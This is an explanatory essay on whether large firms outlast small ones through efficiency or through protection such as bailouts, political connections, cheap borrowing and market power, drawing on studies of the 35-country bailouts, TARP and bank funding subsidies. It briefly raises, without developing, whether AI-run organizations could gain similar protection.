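# How bailouts, political connections and market power help large firms survive, and whether organizations run by AI could do the same

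## What does a firm's survival tell us about its efficiency?

Large firms close less often than small ones, and economists explain the gap in two ways. The first is that large firms are more efficient. They get more out of the same labor and materials, so they win customers and grow, and by the time a firm is large it has already beaten many rivals. The second is that large firms are protected. A government may refuse to let them fail, lenders may charge them less because they expect a rescue, officials may favor them, or customers may have no alternative. Both explanations are probably partly right. The balance between them matters for living standards, because an economy that keeps its inefficient firms produces less than it could. It also bears on the newer question of whether an organization in which AI agents (software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) make most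 of the operating decisions could get the same protection.

### How often firms close

About 7.5 percent of US firms, some 400,000, closed each year between 2015 and 2018, according to *Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Crane, Decker and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Federal Reserve economists that uses Census Bureau records. These firms accounted for only about 2 percent of employment because most firms that close are tiny. Businesses with fewer than five employees largely determine the overall exit rate. Canada had the same pattern from 2000 to 2008, when the exit rate averaged 9.0 percent of firms and 1.6 percent of jobs, according to Statistics Canada.

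Large firms in trouble usually shrink and stay open. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics breakdown of US job losses, firms with 1,000 or more employees account for 18.4 percent of all jobs lost but 0.6 percent of jobs lost at firms that closed. Firms with one to four employees account for 56.7 percent of jobs lost at firms that closed. The breakdown implies that closure explains roughly six in ten of the jobs lost at the smallest firms and about one in two hundred at the largest.

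A firm's *exit hazard* is the chance that it closes in a given year if it is still operating. Statistical agencies mostly publish the exit rate, which averages that chance over many firms. *What Matters More*, a paper on Census Bureau data, contrasts the exit rate with the survival rate, which is the share of a group of new businesses still open after some number of years. The two can give very different impressions of the same economy because the hazard changes as a firm ages. Crane and colleagues note that among US firms with fewer than five employees, more than 20 percent of those in their first year closed, against well under 10 percent of those aged ten or more. Large firms are usually old, so age may explain part of why they seem safer. The Census Bureau's *About this Program* makes a similar point about growth, noting that some research suggests a business's age, more than its size,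 determines what it adds to jobs and productivity.

Closure rates for large firms also depend on how firm size is measured. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Data on Business Employment Dynamics by Age and Size*, a business closes if it had employees in March of one year and none in March of the next. The agency sorts firms by size in two ways, using either their employment in the first March or the average of the two. Under the averaging method, a firm that employed 800 people and then shut has an average size of 400, so its closure is counted among firms with 100 to 499 employees. This makes the largest firms look somewhat less likely to close than they are.

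Not every exit is a failure, either. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Counts of Australian Businesses, including Entries and Exits* (2026) gives an exit rate of 13.8 percent for the year to June 2026. But the bureau's *Counts of Australian Businesses, including Entries and Exits methodology* (2026) lists sales, mergers and major restructurings among the events behind an exit, so a founder who sells a thriving company to a bigger one can add to the exit count.

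In British data, the rate of business failure depends heavily on how failure is defined. The Office for National Statistics counted 280,000 business deaths in the UK in 2024, a rate of 9.8 percent. Insolvency, the formal procedure for a company that cannot pay its debts, is far rarer. *Business Insolvency Demography 2015 to 2025* (Tuersley, 2026) reports 116 insolvencies per 10,000 businesses in England and Wales in 2025, or 1.16 percent. The rate was 82 per 10,000 for businesses with no more than one employee, 269 for those with 20 to 49, and lower than that for those with 250 or more. In 2020, however, businesses with 250 or more employees had the highest rate of any size group.

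The figure for the smallest businesses is probably low because many of them shut without leaving unpaid debts, and Tuersley's figures exclude solvent closures. Large businesses that become insolvent often don't close. Administration, a procedure under which a business can continue as a going concern, made up 40 percent of insolvencies among businesses with 100 or more employees, compared with 6 percent among all businesses. So large firms are less likely to close, but the claim that they are less likely to become insolvent is much weaker.

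### The case for efficiency

The usual measure of efficiency is *productivity*, or output per unit of input, such as chairs made per hour of labor. *Selection* is the process by which some kinds of organization become more common because they survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. When selection favors productive firms, better firms replace worse ones, which is called *creative destruction*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as new businesses, ideas and technology replacing outdated ones, and notes that many regard it as a main driver of economic growth.

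On this view, new firms enter without knowing how efficient they are. Those with high costs lose money and close, usually while young and small. Those with low costs expand because they can undercut their rivals or earn more on each sale. After fifteen or twenty years, the large firms in an industry have mostly passed this test many times, so their size and low risk of closing are evidence of their efficiency.

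Crane and colleagues, citing research on productivity, write that exit generally raises the productivity of the whole economy because more productive entrants replace the less productive firms that leave. Leming, Sadeghi and colleagues (2010) followed the US business locations that opened in March 1994. The average size of those still open rose from 7.5 employees at the start to 17.8 in 2009. The researchers write that surviving locations probably grew, and that small ones may also have closed at a higher rate, which raises the average even if nobody hires.

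The efficiency account predicts that some small firms will grow and others will die early. The same pattern would appear if the survivors had grown on cheap credit and public contracts.

Less productive firms can also outlast more productive ones without any favoritism. Crane and colleagues point out that during the pandemic the timing of outbreaks and lockdowns could decide which businesses closed, so many productive ones might fail while support programs saved some unproductive ones. Size also helps firms survive, because a chain with forty shops can close five and carry on, while a firm that closes its only shop is gone. And markets reward profit, which can come from high prices as well as from productivity.

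### The case for protection

*Protection* here means any survival advantage a firm gets from government action or weak competition rather than from productivity. A firm is *entrenched* if it survives mainly because of protection.

- **Bailouts.** A bailout is government help that keeps a failing firm, or its creditors, from bearing its losses. Governments have most reason to offer one when they believe that a firm's collapse would do too much damage to everyone else, and the name for that belief is "too big to fail".
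- **Cheap borrowing.** If creditors expect a bailout they lend at lower interest. The firm collects this saving, the funding subsidy, every year, including all the years in which it needs no rescue.
- **Political ties.** Firms build ties by appointing directors with political experience, by hiring former officials and by giving to campaigns. In return, according to Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), in *Politics and Finance*, a review of the research, they gain access to government contracts, cheaper debt, bailouts, information about policy and lighter enforcement.
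- **Lobbying.** Firms also pay to argue their case to lawmakers and regulators. Some lobbying just passes on information. Where its purpose is to win income through political favor and not by producing more, economists call it *rent-seeking*. Federal lobbying outlays in the United States went from $2.7 billion in 2000 to $4.4 billion in 2024, in figures that Akey and colleagues take from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.
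- **Market power.** A firm has market power when it can keep its prices above cost without losing its customers to rivals. The margin lets it survive with higher costs than a firm in a crowded market could bear.

These advantages can reinforce one another. A bank that borrows cheaply can grow faster, and governments are more afraid to let a larger bank fail. A firm with high profit margins has more to spend on lobbying, possibly for the rules that keep its competitors out.

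These protections do not always keep inefficient firms alive. Akey and colleagues report that political ties can destroy value in periods of political upheaval, when a firm may be connected to the wrong people. A rescue may also preserve a productive firm. Crane and colleagues observe that when a whole firm closes, its brand and its workers' unwritten knowledge of how to make and deliver its product are lost. Supporting a productive firm through a panic may be cheaper than rebuilding it. Evidence that a firm is protected therefore does not establish that it is inefficient, which has to be shown separately.

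### Why a raw comparison proves so little

Suppose two hypothetical firms each have a 2 percent chance of closing in the coming year. The first has low costs and no political connections. The second has high costs, and its chance of closing would be 10 percent if a ministry were not ready to step in. Someone who looked only at closures could not tell the two firms apart.

These causes are harder to separate in real data because they tend to occur together. Large firms are on average more productive and better connected, and governments are more likely to rescue them. If connected firms close less often than unconnected ones, the connection may have helped, or politicians may prefer to associate with successful companies. A simple comparison can also understate how much connections help. Firms that expect trouble have a particularly strong reason to hire a former minister, so the connected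 group may include more firms that were already struggling. Akey and colleagues raise a related difficulty with research on legislators' votes. Firms and politicians who already want the same policies tend to find each other, so it is hard to say whether the tie changed anything.

Measuring productivity directly does not fully solve this. Researchers usually know a firm's revenue but seldom know how many units it made or how good they were, so they divide revenue by inputs. A firm then looks more productive if it overcharges or has a generous government contract, which means that measured productivity includes some of the benefits of market power and political connections. Several of the studies that Akey and colleagues review find that connected firms do get better contract terms.

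### What evidence can separate them

One approach is to pair each politically connected firm with an unconnected one of similar size, age, industry and productivity, or to use a statistical model that holds those characteristics fixed (*controls for* them). This removes the crudest errors, but it cannot account for differences the researcher does not observe, such as the quality of the managers. Also, if political ties helped a firm become large in the first place, controlling for size removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. It is safer to report results with and without the size control and see how much they change.

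Close elections offer something nearer to an experiment. When firms give money to congressional candidates who narrowly win or lose, chance largely decides which firms end up with a friend in office, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, including productivity. A 2015 study by Akey compared such firms and found that a win created value for the connected firms' shareholders and that those firms' sales rose afterward. The comparison covers only firms that back candidates in tight races, and it measures share prices and sales rather than survival.

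Share-price reactions to sudden news about a politician provide similar evidence. Akey and colleagues recount that a 1990 study by Roberts found large falls in the share prices of firms tied to Henry Jackson, a senior US senator on the Armed Services Committee, after his unexpected death. A 2001 study by Fisman found that Indonesian firms linked to Suharto, the country's dictator, lost value on rumors that his health was failing. The firms' factories and staff did not change on those days, so the fall in price is a fair estimate of what investors thought the tie was worth.

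Investors can be wrong, and studies of the same event can reach conflicting results. After the Supreme Court loosened the rules on corporate political spending in *Citizens United*, one study found that politically active firms gained value, another found that they lost value, and a third found no reliable change. Akey and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to how each study defined a political connection.

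Two studies in the same review find that connected firms in the United States pay lower interest margins on bank loans, but not on debt raised in public markets. If those firms were really safer, we would expect both kinds of lender to charge them less. This suggests that banks favor them, though it is not conclusive, since a bank may also know things about its borrower that investors in public markets do not.

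### Reading a hazard coefficient

Studies of survival often report their results as a *hazard coefficient*, a number that describes how some characteristic goes together with the chance of closing, with the other characteristics in the model held fixed. If the coefficient is *b*, a firm with the characteristic has the exit hazard of an otherwise similar firm multiplied by *e* to the power *b*, where *e* is about 2.718:

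hazard with the characteristic = hazard without it × *e*^*b*

A coefficient of zero multiplies the hazard by one and so means no difference. A negative coefficient means a lower chance of closing and a positive one a higher chance. Suppose that a study finds *b* = −0.5 for firms that employ a politician. Since *e*^−0.5 is about 0.61, the chance of closing is 39 percent lower. For a firm that would otherwise face the US average of 7.5 percent a year, that means about 4.5 percent. Small differences of this kind build up: if the yearly chance stayed constant, about 46 percent of firms would still be open after ten years at the higher rate and about 63 percent at the lower one. (The formula is exact for a hazard measured from moment to moment, and a close approximation for a yearly chance when that chance is small.)

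The effect in percentage points depends on the starting hazard. A coefficient that takes three points off a hazard of 7.5 percent takes only 0.4 points off a hazard of 1 percent, so a large coefficient among very safe firms may mean only a small difference in the number of closures. Some studies use a different model, in which the coefficient gives the change in percentage points directly, so the two kinds of coefficient can't be compared without conversion. Estimates also have a margin of error. If the plausible range for *b* runs from −0.9 to −0.1, the reduction in the hazard could be anywhere from 59 percent to 10 percent.

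For a characteristic that comes in degrees, such as size, the coefficient applies to each unit of the scale. Researchers generally use the logarithm of employment, so with a coefficient of −0.2, a firm with ten times as many employees has its hazard multiplied by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. Suppose that employing politicians has no effect on survival, but that the firms that employ them are ten times larger than the rest. A study that left size out of the model would find that connected firms had a 37 percent lower hazard of closing, and would wrongly attribute the difference to their connections.

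## Which failing firms do governments rescue, and do political connections matter?

Bailouts are the most direct form of protection, but few governments admit to having a policy of granting them. Ministers usually say that badly run firms should be left to fail, and most do fail. But governments often bail out very large ones.

### Why governments break the promise

The promise is easy to make when no large firm is in trouble, and it is sensible at that point. Suppose the collapse of some large firm would cost the economy $30 billion in lost jobs, unpaid suppliers and frightened lenders, and a rescue would cost $10 billion. Suppose also that the firm, if it expects no help, runs itself carefully and has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If it expects help, it borrows more, takes bigger gambles and has a 10 percent chance of failing. The average yearly cost is then:

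- $0.6 billion if the firm believes there will be no rescue (2 percent of $30 billion);
- $1 billion if the firm expects a rescue and gets one (10 percent of $10 billion);
- $3 billion if the firm expects a rescue and the government refuses (10 percent of $30 billion).

The government prefers the first outcome, so it promises not to bail firms out. Once the firm starts to fail, it is too late for the promise to encourage careful behavior, and the choice is between losing $30 billion and losing $10 billion. The firm's managers and lenders can foresee this choice years in advance, so they conclude that the government will pay and ignore the promise, and the economy ends up with the second outcome.

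A government could refuse anyway, to make other firms more careful. But the minister who refuses takes the blame for the collapse, and any benefit comes later, probably under another minister. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, where a policy that is best when announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

Bailouts would be good policy in this example if the firm's chance of failing stayed below 6 percent when it expected a rescue. At 4 percent, rescuing would cost $0.4 billion a year, less than a promise not to rescue that everyone believed. Much of the disagreement about bailouts is therefore about how much riskier firms become when they expect one.

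The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied the same behavior in socialist economies. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must eventually close when it spends more than it earns, and a *soft budget constraint* if somebody else covers the loss. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes an appreciation by the economist Gérard Roland, who recounts Kornai's argument that loss-making state enterprises never shut down and so hardly responded to prices. They had little reason to economize on steel or labor, so they asked for more of both, and the extra demand led to general shortages.

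*The Soft Budget Constraint*, an article on Kornai's idea, notes that creditors as well as governments can rescue a failing firm, by lending it more. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a firm that will repay only $10 million if it closes now. If lending another $20 million would keep the firm going and raise total repayments to $50 million, the bank does better to lend, even though it would never have made the original loan had it known this would happen.

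In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) looked at Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the first socialist countries to try some decentralization, and observed that mixed economies had some of the same symptoms. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2004) later concluded that this syndrome can arise in any economic system.

### Open and hidden help

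In an overt bailout, the government gives a firm cash, buys shares or bonds that nobody else wants, lends to it below the market rate or guarantees its loans. These measures cost money that somebody has to account for, and newspapers report them.

Governments can also rescue firms covertly. A regulator can let a bank stay open after its capital has fallen below the legal minimum, a practice called *forbearance*. A tax office can postpone a bill, or a ministry can keep out a foreign rival so that a weak domestic firm can charge more. A state-owned bank can renew a loan that a private bank would call in. Akey and colleagues list forbearance among the benefits that researchers have traced to political ties, and cite Dinç's finding that government-owned banks lend more in election years than private banks do.

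Governments have reasons to prefer covert rescues. A covert rescue may need no vote in parliament, its cost may never appear in a budget, and officials can deny that it took place. In 1998 Malaysia's national shipping line agreed to buy ships and subsidiaries from a company run by a son of the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. A government adviser said the deal was commercial and not a bailout, but researchers who later studied corporate rescues counted it as one.

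Counts of bailouts mostly capture overt rescues. If politically connected firms also get more covert help than other firms, these counts understate the value of connections.

### Rescues in 35 countries

The broadest study of overt bailouts is *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, by Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006). From 20,202 listed companies, they identified 450, in 35 countries, that had a tie to a politician in their home country at the start of 1997. A firm counted as connected if one of its top officers, or a shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes, was a head of state, a government minister or a member of the national parliament. It also counted if a relative of a head of state or minister was an officer or shareholder of this kind, if *The Economist*, *Forbes* or *Fortune* had described an officer or large shareholder as a politician's friend, or if earlier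 research had identified a tie.

The researchers then matched each connected firm with an unconnected one. For 282 firms they found a partner in the same country and the same narrow industry, with a stock market value within 40 percent of the connected firm's. For another 87 they used a broader definition of the industry, and for the last 81 they took the closest match in size from any country. The median connected firm was still larger, worth $520 million compared with $407 million for the median partner.

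To find bailouts between 1997 and 2002, the researchers searched news databases for each company's name alongside words such as "rescue" and "aid", and checked that the home government had transferred money to a firm in trouble. They counted loan guarantees and purchases of the firm's assets. They counted tax relief only if it was tied directly to the rescue, so the study leaves out most covert help.

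Governments rescued 51 of the connected firms and 20 of their partners:

| Group | Connected firms rescued | Matched unconnected firms rescued |
|---|---|---|
| All 450 pairs | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Pairs in countries with IMF or World Bank loans | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| Pairs in countries without such loans | 5.1% | 2.5% |

Governments were more likely to rescue firms that were large, privatized or financially weak at the outset. Among firms similar in these respects, politically connected ones still had roughly twice the odds of being rescued. A country's reputation for corruption made no reliable difference. The link between connections and rescue was stronger with banks excluded, so fear of a banking panic does not explain it.

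They also checked whether struggling firms had formed political ties in order to get a bailout. This is unlikely, because ties more than nine years old at the start of the study were about as strongly associated with rescue as newer ones.

The gap in rescue rates between connected and unconnected firms varies a good deal, however. Malaysia accounts for 17 of the 51 rescues of connected firms, and the result weakens in some tests that exclude Malaysia but does not disappear. The gap depends even more on how the connection was identified. Of the 96 firms whose connections came from earlier research, governments rescued 26 percent, against 5 percent of the firms paired with them. Much of that research was about political favoritism in Asia, so it may have picked out the most notorious cases. Without those 96 pairs, the rescue rates are about 7 percent for connected firms and 4 percent for the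 others, a much smaller gap than in the full sample. Among firms connected through a politician's relative or friend, there was no gap.

Another problem is that the rates are shares of all the firms in each group, not just the failing ones, so connected firms could get more bailouts because they get into trouble more often. Faccio and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that the two groups had similar average profits in four of the six years, and that connected firms did worse in one year and better in another. This is some evidence, but two groups can have the same average profit and different numbers of near-bankrupt firms. Connected firms also carried more debt, which would make them more fragile at any given level of profit.

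The gap gives a rough idea of how much overt bailouts could add to survival. If every rescue saved a firm that would otherwise have closed, the extra rescues would have kept open about 7 more connected firms in every 100 over six years. That would cut the yearly chance of closing by a little over one percentage point, which is a lot for large listed companies, since few of them close in any year. This probably overestimates the effect, because some rescued firms would have survived without help.

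#### What international loans changed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lend to governments, often in a crisis, and critics have long complained that some of this money ends up with the ruling party's friends. After adjusting for differences between firms and countries, Faccio and colleagues estimate that 18.8 percent of connected firms and 9.2 percent of unconnected ones get a bailout in countries with such loans. In countries without them, the figures are 4.9 and 2.2 percent. The gap between connected and unconnected firms is 9.6 percentage points with loans and 2.7 without, and the researchers conclude that connected firms benefit disproportionately.

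A connected firm is about twice as likely as an unconnected one to get a bailout whether or not its country received a loan, so the proportional advantage barely changes. Bailouts are roughly four times as common in countries that received loans, for both kinds of firm, but the figures don't establish that the loans caused the rescues. Many of the loans in this period followed the Asian financial crisis, when a lot of firms were failing at once, and a country counts as a recipient even if its loan came after the firm's bailout. The study does support the claim that a crisis makes political ties more valuable, because there are many more rescues to hand out.

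#### What happened to the firms afterward

The researchers tracked the rescued firms' return on assets (earnings before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the firm owns) for two years. They compared each rescued firm with its partner, or with its industry where data on the partner were missing.

Two years before the rescue, the connected firms trailed their partners by 2.3 percentage points and the unconnected firms trailed theirs by 1.8. In the year after the rescue, the connected firms trailed by 8.1 points and the unconnected ones by 2.1. A year later, the connected firms were still 6.2 points behind, while the unconnected ones were slightly ahead. Over the five years around the rescue, debt rose from 38 to 52 percent of assets at the connected firms and fell from 31 to 26 percent at the unconnected ones.

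The heavier debt does not explain the poor results, because the profit measure excludes interest. The most likely explanation is that governments set a lower bar for connected firms, and that lenders kept lending to them because they expected another rescue if the firms got into trouble again. But the comparison rests on few cases, as the second-year figures cover 45 rescues of connected firms and only 15 of unconnected ones.

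### The American bank rescue of 2008

The US rescue of 2008 is a cleaner test, since every bank faced the same program at the same time. In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Its largest early part, the Capital Purchase Program, invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that, and received the right to buy some ordinary shares later. A bank applied to its regulator on a two-page form, and the Treasury made the final decision.

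Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, read the filings of eligible listed banks to find out which had applied for government funds. They left out the eight very large banks that received money on the first day, because the government would probably have funded them whatever their connections. Of the remaining 529 banks, 424 applied, regulators approved 337, and 51 of those turned the money down.

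The study measures connections in four ways, and each went with a higher chance of approval after the researchers accounted for the bank's size, age and financial health:

| Measure of connection | Increase in chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | 6.3 points |
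| More lobbying on banking issues, relative to the bank's size | 7.6 points |
| More campaign money to members of those subcommittees, relative to size | 5.0 points |

The last two figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of a substantial difference between banks. Since regulators approved about 80 percent of applications, a gain of nine points would cut a typical bank's risk of rejection almost in half. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's size went with a gain of 16.9 points, more than twice the 7.1 points for an index that combines all four kinds of connection.

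Duchin and Sosyura tested whether connected banks were simply better run, or more important to the financial system, in ways that the controls missed. They looked at connections that were unlikely to influence approval: directors whose ties to regulators had lapsed before the program began, House members who had already left the committee, lobbying aimed at unrelated agencies, and donations to candidates who challenged sitting members and lost. If connections were only a sign of better or more important banks, these should have predicted approval too, but none reliably did. The main result also held when the researchers compared banks of nearly the same size in the same state, and when they controlled for an estimate of how much each bank's distress would endanger the rest of the financial system.

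Afterward, the best-connected 25 percent of recipients did worse than the least-connected 25 percent, though the two groups had performed about equally well before the program. The best-connected banks' return on assets fell by an extra 0.2 percentage points a quarter, a large amount when the median bank was earning about 0.5 percent, and their shares lagged by 1.4 points a quarter. This counts against the most charitable explanation for the approvals, that connections helped officials learn which banks were sound, because the connected banks should then have done better.

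The program was meant for viable banks, more profitable applicants were more likely to win approval, and many of the rejected banks survived. So the study is mainly about who received public capital on good terms in a panic, and less about who escaped bankruptcy.

Blau, Brough and Thomas (2013), in *Corporate lobbying, political connections, and the bailout of banks*, also found that banks that lobbied or had political ties were more likely to get TARP money, got more of it and got it sooner. *Political connections and informed trading* reports that, at connected banks, share purchases by insiders before TARP were associated with larger jumps in the share price when the bank's own award became public. There was no such pattern at unconnected banks. The insiders at connected banks seem to have had a better idea of what was coming.

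#### Help from a central bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also made emergency loans during the crisis, which peaked at about $1 trillion outstanding. The Fed is supposed to be independent of politics, so its lending should be a harder test of whether connections matter. Blau (2013), in *Central Bank Intervention and the Role of Political Connections*, still found that banks that had lobbied, or that employed politically connected people, were 10 to 17 percent more likely to receive emergency loans than similar banks without such ties. Connected banks also borrowed more, and those that lobbied stayed in debt to the Fed for longer.

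Blau doubts that the Fed was doing favors. Only five banks in the sample had lobbied the Fed in the ten years before the crisis, and the result held when they were excluded. He suggests instead that officials may have known more about connected banks, or that those banks may have been more willing to ask for public money or may have taken more risks because they expected help. The last explanation is another example of the soft budget constraint, and if it is right, connections could cost the public money even when no official does anyone a favor.

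#### Who gets to buy a failed bank

Connections may also matter when the government lets a bank fail, by helping a competitor buy it. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, usually auctions a failed bank to a healthy one and absorbs part of the losses. *Winning Connections?* estimates that lobbying raised a bidder's chance of winning the auction by 26.4 percentage points, and that the insurance fund gave up $7.4 billion to lobbying bidders, about a sixth of its total losses on these failures. The lobbying banks performed worse after their purchases than other buyers did.

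The evidence on non-financial firms is more limited, but Akey and colleagues cite two studies, Adelino and Dinç (2014) and Duchin and Hackney (2021), which found that political connections also affected how governments distributed support to these firms in hard times.

### Lehman Brothers, the car makers and Credit Suisse

Statistics on hundreds of firms are not very informative about the very largest ones, because there are few firms that large and researchers often leave them out, as Duchin and Sosyura did. Individual cases are more informative.

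| Firm | What the government did | What shareholders got | What lenders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Refused to fund a rescue, and the firm went bankrupt | Nothing | Heavy losses |
| General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–2009 | Lent them money, then financed their passage through bankruptcy | Almost nothing | Heavy losses for many |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Supported a sale to its rival UBS with central bank loans and a guarantee against losses | About 3 billion Swiss francs in UBS shares | Repayment in full for most, but nothing for holders of about 16 billion francs of special bonds |

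Lehman was a Wall Street investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. Six months earlier the Fed had helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, so investors had reason to expect similar help for Lehman. No buyer came forward in time, and officials said afterward that the Fed could not lawfully lend to a firm without enough good collateral. Critics dispute that Lehman lacked the collateral. Lehman had political connections, including a senior executive who was a cousin of President George W. Bush.

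The government's refusal to rescue failing firms lasted only about a day. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer American International Group, and within a month the Treasury was buying shares in banks across the country. After seeing the damage from one collapse, officials were much more worried about allowing another.

General Motors and Chrysler had to wait longer. Congress failed to pass a rescue bill in December 2008, so the Bush administration lent them money from TARP, although Congress had created that program to stabilize the financial system. The Obama administration then made further support depend on a restructuring in bankruptcy court, which both firms entered in 2009. They shed debt, closed plants and dealerships, and stayed in business, but the rescue did not save their owners. The Treasury spent about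 $80 billion on its whole program for the auto industry and got back roughly $70 billion.

Credit Suisse had been losing money and depositors for months when the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend in March 2023. The sale ended the bank's independence but protected most of its lenders and even left something for its shareholders, nearly the reverse of what the US government had done for the car makers. UBS gave up the government's guarantee that August without having used it.

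These cases complicate the link between bailouts and survival. A table of business closures would count Credit Suisse as an exit, although the state committed enormous sums to it, and General Motors as a survivor, although it went bankrupt. The table would not show who escaped the losses, which matters more for the incentives described earlier because lenders' expectations about who will escape them affect what large banks pay to borrow.

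The cases also suggest that, at this scale, political connections matter less than timing, the available legal powers and whether there is a willing buyer. All of these firms had access to senior officials. Lehman went unrescued partly because it failed before the government had a program that could save it.

### Does the danger of wider losses explain the pattern?

Defenders of bailouts argue that a large firm's failure damages firms and workers who did nothing wrong, whether or not the failing firm is any good. Lenders to a failed bank take losses and may fail in turn. Other lenders, unsure who is exposed, stop lending to everyone. After Lehman collapsed, a money market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Investors then pulled out of similar funds, and ordinary companies struggled to raise the short-term loans they used to pay their bills. A car maker's failure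 can spread to its competitors through the suppliers they share.

On this view a rescue can be worthwhile even if the government loses money on it, so the poor results of connected firms after a bailout are weaker evidence of waste than they appear. Faccio and colleagues call such bailouts wasteful on the assumption that private investors normally direct money to its best use. That assumption is doubtful in a panic, when investors refuse to fund sound firms along with unsound ones. Their measure, the firm's own profits, also leaves out any benefit to its suppliers, workers and lenders.

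But preventing wider losses seems to be only part of the reason governments rescue firms. As that aim would predict, large firms were more likely to get a bailout in the 35-country study, and the banks whose distress posed the greatest danger to the system were more likely to win TARP approval. If that were the whole explanation, however, a political tie should make no difference between two equally important firms, and in both studies it does. It is hard to see why a bank would become more dangerous to the economy because its headquarters lies in the district of a congressman on the relevant subcommittee, or less dangerous when he leaves it.

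The danger of wider losses is thus a reasonable justification for having a rescue program, but not for the way these programs chose among firms. Favoritism does more harm when money is scarce, because rescuing an unimportant connected firm may then mean letting an important unconnected one fail, which causes the damage the program was meant to prevent. If the government rescues both, it only wastes some money. Neither study measures how often important firms were left to fail in this way.

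Evidence on the wider benefits of the US program is mixed as well. In a separate 2010 paper, Duchin and Sosyura found that banks receiving TARP capital took significantly more risk afterward but hardly changed how much they lent, although more lending was one of the main benefits officials had promised. The program may still have prevented a general collapse, but comparing banks would not reveal that benefit because every bank would have shared it.

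## How much more cheaply do big banks borrow because creditors expect a rescue?

Most research on the funding subsidy, the interest a firm saves because its creditors expect a bailout, is about banks. Banks borrow far more than other companies relative to their size, and their debt often trades at prices researchers can look up.

### How an expected rescue becomes a lower interest rate

Lenders charge a bank more than they charge a safe government, and the difference is the bank's *credit spread*. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a spread of 100 basis points adds $10 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, split the spread into three parts:

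credit spread = no-bailout probability × default probability × loss given default

The default probability is the chance that the bank becomes unable to pay its debts in a given year. The loss given default is the share of their money that lenders lose if that happens and nobody rescues the bank. The *no-bailout probability* is the chance that nobody rescues the bank if it can't pay.

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. With no prospect of a rescue, they would want 1 percent a year (100 basis points) in extra interest to cover the average loss. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that the government would rescue the bank, they would want only 70 basis points. On $200 billion of debt, that saves the bank $600 million a year.

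If the bank then makes riskier loans and its chance of failing doubles to 4 percent, its spread rises by 70 basis points, compared with 100 for an unprotected bank. A protected bank pays too little for extra risk, so economists expect it to take more. *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem* (Siegert and Willison, 2015), a Bank of England review of the research, describes two further distortions. If governments repay a bank's lenders but let its shareholders lose, the bank has a reason to fund itself with more debt and less money from shareholders. Banks also have a reason to merge until they are big enough to be worth rescuing. The review cites an estimate by Brewer and Jagtiani that US acquirers paid about $15.3 billion extra between 1991 and 2004 for purchases that took them past $100 billion in assets.

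Nobody can directly observe the probability that a bank won't be bailed out. Researchers observe the spread, estimate the bank's risk from its accounts or share price, and attribute the unexplained part of the spread to an expected rescue. If they overestimate how risky the big banks are, they will overestimate the subsidy.

### American bonds, 1990 to 2011

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2013), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, collected bond prices for 567 US financial firms. They measured how far each bond's yield exceeded that of a US Treasury bond of the same maturity, and tested whether the largest tenth of firms by assets paid less than others of equal risk. Their main measure of risk was *distance to default*, the gap between the value of a firm's assets and its debts, divided by the typical size of swings in asset value.

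The largest firms paid about 24 basis points less to borrow on average over the whole period, and more than 100 less in 2009. Applied to all their debts that the government did not formally insure, that saving comes to about $30 billion a year, and over $170 billion in 2009. Firms in the middle of the size range had no reliable advantage, whereas we would expect the saving to grow gradually with size if it came from ordinary benefits of scale, such as a wider spread of loans.

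Acharya and colleagues give several pieces of evidence against the idea that very large firms pay lower spreads because they are safer in ways that distance to default misses. The largest firms were no less risky than the rest on their measures. Among small and medium-sized firms, riskier ones paid higher spreads, but this link almost disappeared among the largest. After the government helped rescue Bear Stearns in March 2008, spreads fell more at larger firms than at smaller ones, and after it let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, they rose more at larger firms. The news about rescues is a more convincing explanation for these changes than a shift in how well the firms were run, although Lehman's collapse may also have hurt large firms more through their dealings with it.

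Siegert and Willison describe a neater test, in which Jacewitz and Pogach compared the interest banks paid on two kinds of deposit account. One had a minimum balance of $25,000, which federal insurance covered, and the other had a minimum of $100,000, which it did not fully cover. The two accounts offer much the same service, so the gap between their rates should mostly reflect the fear of losing uninsured money. Between 2006 and 2008 that gap was 39 basis points smaller at banks with more than $200 billion in assets. The big banks' advantage disappeared when the government raised the insurance limit to $250,000 in 2008. Better branches or a more famous name would not easily explain that change.

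A hypothetical bank with $1 trillion in assets, $400 billion of uninsured debt and yearly profits of 1 percent of its assets would save $960 million a year by borrowing 24 basis points more cheaply, or nearly a tenth of its profits. It could be noticeably worse run than its competitors and still match their results. Any effect on survival is an inference, since these studies measure prices and do not follow banks until they close. But Siegert and Willison report a related finding by Davies and Tracey, who looked at whether large banks operate at lower cost per unit of business. Once they controlled for too-big-to-fail status, the cost advantage of size in their sample disappeared. So some of what looks like efficiency in large banks probably comes from the subsidy.

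### What changed after Lehman

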